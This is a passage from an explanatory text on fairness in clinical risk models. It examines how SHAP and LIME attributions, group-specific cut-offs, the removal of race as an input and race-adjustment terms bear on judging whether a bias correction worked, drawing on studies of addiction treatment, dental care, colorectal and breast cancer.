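A correction can change the pattern of contributions, but that pattern is hard to interpret. In simulations, *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) found that mitigation usually spread the contributions over more inputs, so that a few no longer dominated. Some strong interactions between inputs remained because weakening them would have reduced accuracy too much, and redundant ones typically didn't change. An even spread could mean that the model relies less on one proxy, or that the same information now reaches the score through many inputs.

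### Explaining the shift afterwards

People can easily find a social explanation for whichever inputs move in an attribution ranking after a bias correction. Lucas, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An ExplainableFair Framework for Prediction of Substance Use Disorder Treatment Completion*, built a model to predict which patients would fail to complete addiction treatment, using 10,673 treatment episodes from a large American provider. They trained a logistic regression for accuracy, then trained it further with a penalty on squared differences in true and false positive rates between groups, once for race and once for sex. They compared SHAP rankings before and after the further training.

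The disparity measure, the average of the two differences in error rates, fell from 0.0725 to 0.0298 for race and from 0.0603 to 0.0282 for sex. The AUC barely changed, but specificity fell from about 81% to 75%, so more patients who would have completed treatment got a warning. The five most important inputs stayed largely the same. Lower in the ranking, days in intensive outpatient treatment and mental health symptoms moved up in the race-corrected model, while documented risk of relapse and days in continuing care moved down.

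Lucas and colleagues suggest that the continuing care on offer may therefore be less helpful to marginalised patients, and that treatment within their own communities may suit them better. The shift isn't good evidence for either idea, though both are plausible. The second round of training chose weights that made error rates more equal, and did not estimate what would happen if patients received different care. Ranks also exaggerate changes among minor inputs, because when several inputs have nearly equal importance, a tiny change in one's contribution can move it many places. Each test set contained only about 18 episodes in which a patient who was not White failed to complete treatment, so a single episode could move that group's true positive rate by more than 5 percentage points. Averaging over ten random splits reduces this noise, but the splits reuse the same patients.

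Attributions cannot test whether a bias has been corrected if both fewer and more gender-related inputs would count as success. In a September preprint, *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, Neufang, Akhrif and Beyan (2026) applied mitigation to models that distinguish Alzheimer's disease from milder cognitive impairment. They had expected it to move the models away from demographic proxies and towards features of the disease. Instead, LIME explanations showed that more gender-related inputs, including caregiving and retirement, contributed significantly after mitigation, in both women and men. Neufang and colleagues interpret this increase as a more balanced representation of biological and social influences on the disease.

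The comparison also covered only the eight people whom the model had misclassified before mitigation and classified correctly afterwards. This logistic regression had little bias to correct. Its equalized odds difference, which the paper reports with a sign, was −0.036 before mitigation (confidence interval −0.19 to 0.13). The main improvement the paper reports is in the ratio of women's to men's positive rates in the data, which went from 1.167 to 0.823. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, so the disparity reversed direction and became slightly larger.

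Some projects publish attributions only for the uncorrected model. *A Fair Individualized Polysocial Risk Score for Identifying Increased Social Risk* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) predicted hospital stays for 10,192 people with type 2 diabetes from social circumstances such as housing, insurance and neighbourhood crime. SHAP ranked housing stability first and insurance type second. The researchers then corrected a linear version of the model, and report that the corrected version missed Black patients who went on to need a hospital stay 1.07 times as often as White ones. The preprint has a placeholder where the ratio before correction should be, so it doesn't show how much the correction achieved, and it gives no attributions for the corrected model.

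New attributions might have been hard to interpret anyway. Huang and colleagues chose the disparate impact remover, which alters the inputs so that their distributions look alike across groups, while keeping the order of patients within each group. Suppose median past cost is $4,000 for Black patients and $6,000 for White patients. After a full repair, the model would receive the same value, perhaps $5,000, for a patient at either median. An attribution for "past cost" would then describe a patient's position within their own racial group, which most readers of the chart would not assume.

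### Corrections that leave the score unchanged

A hospital can also correct its decisions without changing the model. In the table of eight patients, suppose it lowers the cut-off from 50 to 40 for patients without private insurance. Patient 8, who has four conditions and a score of 40, now gets an offer. Patient 6, who has a score of 20 and doesn't need extra care, still doesn't get one. The error gap falls from 50 percentage points to zero. Patient 8's SHAP values are still +10 for conditions and −15 for insurance, because the model and the patient's score haven't changed.

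Lowering the cut-off for Black patients instead would work less well. Patient 8 would get an offer, but so would patient 5, who has the same score and only two conditions. Every patient who needs extra care would then get an offer, but so would half of the Black patients who don't need it, compared with none of the White patients who don't. The equalized odds difference would stay at 0.5, because a gap in false positives would replace the gap in missed cases. Attributions are identical under all three rules, so they can't show whether a cut-off removes the errors or replaces them with others.

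Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested group-specific cut-offs on synthetic patients, so they knew the cause of every gap. They simulated 16 diseases three times each, with 12,000 patients per simulation. The models received no information about insurance, race or income, but some clinical inputs acted as proxies. The researchers chose cut-offs for each insurance group to minimise the equalized odds difference while keeping overall accuracy at 96% or more of its original level. On held-out patients, the difference fell in all 48 runs, from an average of 0.509 to 0.224.

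Before setting the cut-offs, Roy and colleagues rescaled each group's scores to bring predicted risks closer to observed rates. Rescaling alone made the predicted risks more accurate in 33 of the 48 runs, but it improved the equalized odds difference in only 19 and left the average difference at 0.518. The fall from 0.518 to 0.224 therefore came entirely from the cut-offs. They never retrained the underlying model, so its SHAP values would have been the same before and after.

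The size of that improvement depends on how the researchers generated the patients, and it may be smaller in real hospitals. Group-specific cut-offs also require the hospital to know each patient's group at the time of the decision. Insurance status is easy to find out, but using race this way raises legal and ethical questions that the benchmark can't settle.

Attributions can show that a bias is being corrected if they explain a model's error rate instead of its score. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) uses Shapley values and related rules to divide a model's true positive rates between men and women, and then among the inputs. On census data, after an adjustment of the predictions meant to equalize error rates, men accounted for 51.7% of the total and women for 48.3%, and the inputs' contributions differed less than before. But this calculation requires everyone's true outcomes, and an auditor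 who has those can compare men's and women's error rates directly, so the attributions add only a breakdown by input.

### Diagnosing the cause of a gap

To choose a correction, a developer needs to know whether the gap comes from the model's use of proxies or from bad labels. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic for this, using two measurements. The first replaces the suspected proxy inputs of disadvantaged patients with values from a better-off reference group, and records how far the predictions move on average:

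$$\Delta=\frac1n\sum_i\bigl|f(\tilde x_i)-f(x_i)\bigr|$$

Here $\tilde x_i$ is patient $i$ with the replaced inputs. The second measures how much further predictions are from recorded outcomes in the disadvantaged group than among other patients. The diagnostic compares both with the same measurements on matched data without the added bias. It attributes the disparity to the model if the first has risen more and to the labels if the second has risen more. If neither has risen much, it reports no material disparity.

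The diagnostic was right in all 144 controlled cases: 48 with no added bias, 48 with a misleading proxy and 48 with many wrong labels for uninsured patients. But when the researchers gave it the wrong proxy columns, it missed the proxy bias in all 48 runs. It reported no material disparity in 36 runs and attributed the disparity to the labels in the other 12, and its output gave no sign that the columns were wrong. A hospital that received the label result might spend months cleaning its records while the model stayed biased.

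When both causes were present, the diagnostic identified the model as the cause in 21 runs and the labels in 27, because it can report only one. It also depends on the bias-free comparison. In the diabetes simulations, replacing the proxies changed predictions by 0.398 on average when bias was added. It still changed them by 0.282 without added bias, because disadvantaged patients' actual risks were different. A real hospital has no bias-free version of its own patient data, so it could not tell how much of the change to attribute to these differences in risk.

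An auditor who tracks the attributions of a few suspected proxies can make the same mistake. If those attributions shrink after mitigation but the real proxy is an input the auditor isn't tracking, the mitigation will appear to have worked.

### Removing a sensitive input

The simplest correction is to delete race or income from a model. This guarantees that the deleted input gets zero attribution, but it can leave the model's performance unchanged. *Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms for Predicting Foregone Preventive Dental Care* (Schuch, Furtado and colleagues, 2023) used survey data on 32,234 American adults, with 50 inputs, to predict who would go without preventive dental care the following year. Race, ethnicity and income were among the most important inputs according to SHAP. Yet when the researchers removed race and ethnicity, the AUC stayed at 0.84, with the same sensitivity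 and specificity. Removing income or age instead gave the same result.

The other inputs, such as past dental visits and insurance, evidently carried most of the same information. These figures cover the whole sample, so they don't prove that every gap between groups remained. They do show that a model can predict equally well without race, even if race had a large attribution when it was included.

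The cut-offs had a much larger effect. With the standard cut-off of 0.5, the model correctly identified 78% of the White adults who would get preventive care, but only 40% of the Black adults who would. Schuch and colleagues also tried cut-offs based on how common missed care was in each group.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity, White | Sensitivity, Black | Specificity, White | Specificity, Black | Equalized odds difference |
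|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Group-specific | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.14 |

By this measure, the group-specific cut-offs removed more than half of the disparity, largely by flagging fewer Black adults. The share of Black adults who would miss care but were not flagged rose from 6% to 24%. If a flag brings an offer of help, fewer of the Black adults who need help would get it, but if a flag brings a penalty, such as a higher premium, the change would be welcome. The equalized odds difference is 0.14 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether the change is beneficial.

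### When weight on race is the correction

Giving race more weight sometimes corrects a model's error, so a smaller attribution for race isn't always progress. Suppose a disease affects 10% of people with a family history of it and 4% of people without, and 20% of people in each of two equally large groups have that history. The first group's records are complete, but half of the family histories in the second group are missing, perhaps because doctors asked less often.

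Out of 100 patients in the second group, 10 have a recorded history, 10 have an unrecorded one and 80 have none. The risk among the 90 patients without a recorded history is

$$\frac{10\times10\%+80\times4\%}{90}=4.67\%$$

Patients without a recorded history have an average risk of 4% in the first group and about 4.67% in the second. A model that ignores the group has to give them all the same risk, about 4.35%, which is too high for the first group and too low for the second. Its average prediction is 5.48% for the first group and 4.92% for the second, although both groups have a true average risk of 5.2%. If the model instead predicts 4% for these patients in the first group and adds 0.67 points for those in the second, every prediction is right on average and the gap between the groups' average predictions disappears.

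Group membership has a SHAP value of zero in the model that underestimates the second group's risk, and a non-zero value in the corrected model. An auditor who expects attributions to race to shrink when bias is corrected would conclude that the developers had made the bias worse. A term for neighbourhood deprivation could likewise correct for underestimated risk if poorer patients' histories are less complete.

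A biased label can produce the same term. Suppose instead that the records are complete and only 10% of the second group has a family history. The other 90% have a true risk of 4%, but false diagnoses raise their recorded risk to 4.67%. The training data are the same as before, so the model and its attributions are too, but the extra 0.67 points are now an error. Missed diagnoses can also prevent the model from learning a term it needs. In the first version of the example, if doctors missed one in seven cases among the second group's patients without a recorded history, the data would show a risk of 4% and the model would learn no adjustment for them.

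*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) reports a real case that resembles the first version, in a study of colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history of the cancer (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know their family history, although they developed the cancer slightly more often. A reported history raised the odds of cancer by 74% for White participants but made no detectable difference for Black participants. *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* similarly includes family history in its model for European Americans but not in its model for African Americans.

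Zink and colleagues compared a model without race to one that included race and let the effect of family history differ by race. The model without race underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated White participants' risk, while the model with race was more accurate for both groups. Adding race also raised the proportion of Black participants in the higher-risk half of the sample from 66.1% to 74.4%. The AUC for Black participants hardly changed (0.608 to 0.611), so an auditor who looked only at AUC would have missed the improvement.

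However, missing family histories probably explain only a small part of this. If Black participants had a family history as often as White participants report one, about 2.7% of Black participants who report no history would have one, which would raise that group's risk by only about 2%. The odds ratio for family history would fall from 1.74 to 1.71, not to the 0.98 the researchers found. Among people without a reported history, the odds of cancer were 38% higher for Black participants, far more than 2%. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that unequal screening, access to care and environmental factors probably contribute. The race term still corrects the predictions, but neither its size nor its SHAP value shows what it is correcting for.

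Breast cancer screening is a clearer example of the harm that removing race can do. Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, removed race and ethnicity from a model that helps decide how often women have mammograms and whether they need additional imaging. Their data covered 931,186 women. Among those screened every year, the model without race predicted only 61% as many advanced cancers as occurred in Black women, and 128% as many as occurred in Asian women. The original model placed 75.3% of Black women's advanced cancers in its intermediate or high risk groups, while the model without race placed 47.5% there.

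The 61% is more informative than the original model's exact prediction of the number of cancers in every group, because a model with a term for each group will normally match those numbers on the data used to fit it. But including race also raised the share of all Black women placed in the two higher-risk categories from 24.1% to 58.5%, and most of the women in those categories would never develop advanced cancer. Kerlikowske and colleagues argue that finding more of the cancers is worth the extra tests and false alarms. Doctors and patients could reasonably disagree about that, and attributions don't help answer the question.

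The evidence is more mixed for colorectal cancer recurrence after surgery. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) compared models with and without race and ethnicity for 4,230 patients in California. Including them improved the accuracy of predicted risks for Black patients. It also reduced the largest difference between groups in missed recurrences from 8.9 to 7.6 percentage points, although a change that small could easily be chance. But the largest difference in false positive rates rose from 5.6 to 17.8 points, which made the equalized odds difference worse.

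Khor and colleagues also identified recurrences from diagnosis codes and patterns of health care use. They validated this method, but if patients in one group saw doctors less often, more of their recurrences could have gone unrecorded. The model's race term for that group would then be too low, and its predictions would still look accurate because they would be checked against the same records.

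Race terms have caused harm when they rested on a mistaken assumption. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, the older kidney formula delayed transplant referrals because it raised Black patients' estimated kidney function by about 16%, on the theory that they had more muscle. A SHAP chart would have shown a large contribution from race in that formula, just as it would in the breast cancer model.

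Where a race term improves predictions, measuring what it stands for may be better still. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) proposes a method, ARC, that looks for individual characteristics that predict the outcome and explain differences between groups. It then builds models with these characteristics in place of race and compares them with the race-adjusted version, including on people from a different dataset. The paper applies ARC to lung function, using data from 156,526 people in Britain and 3,367 in the United States. In the family-history example, the equivalent would be to ask the second group's patients about their relatives again. With complete records, the group term would shrink to zero because it would no longer improve the predictions.

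### Evidence that a correction worked

Popoola and Sheppard point out that a model's owner can make its attributions look harmless without removing the bias. In the examples above, even an honest owner would need evidence other than attributions, namely outcomes measured independently of the training label and compared by group before and after the correction.

Independent evidence matters most when the label is in doubt. For a model that predicts cost, an auditor can use measures of illness, as in the care-management study. For urinary infections, the strongest check would be a laboratory test for a random sample of children with fever, including those doctors wouldn't normally test. In the family-history example, a cancer registry could show whether patients without a recorded history really develop the disease at a rate of 4.67%, provided the registry doesn't repeat the same diagnostic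 errors.

The comparison should use the cut-offs the hospital uses in practice, and report missed cases and false alarms separately for each group. A single summary figure would have hidden the extra missed cases among Black adults in the dental study. It would also have made the neural network that found two of 138 infections look successful.

It also needs enough patients. Roy and colleagues estimate the smallest gap in true positive rates that an audit can reliably detect as about

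$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of patients in the smaller group who have the outcome and $p$ is a typical positive rate. If $p$ is 0.3, detecting a gap of 10 percentage points takes about 330 such patients. For insurance, the smallest group in their benchmark had an average of 39, enough to detect only a gap of about 29 points.

Finally, the old and new versions should score the same patients, preferably from a period before either could influence their care. If a programme prevents hospital stays among the patients it enrols, those patients will later look like false alarms, and a model that directs help to the right people will seem less accurate. If the old model was already in use, the hospital can avoid this problem by randomly assigning some patients near the cut-off to the programme and comparing how many in each group benefit.
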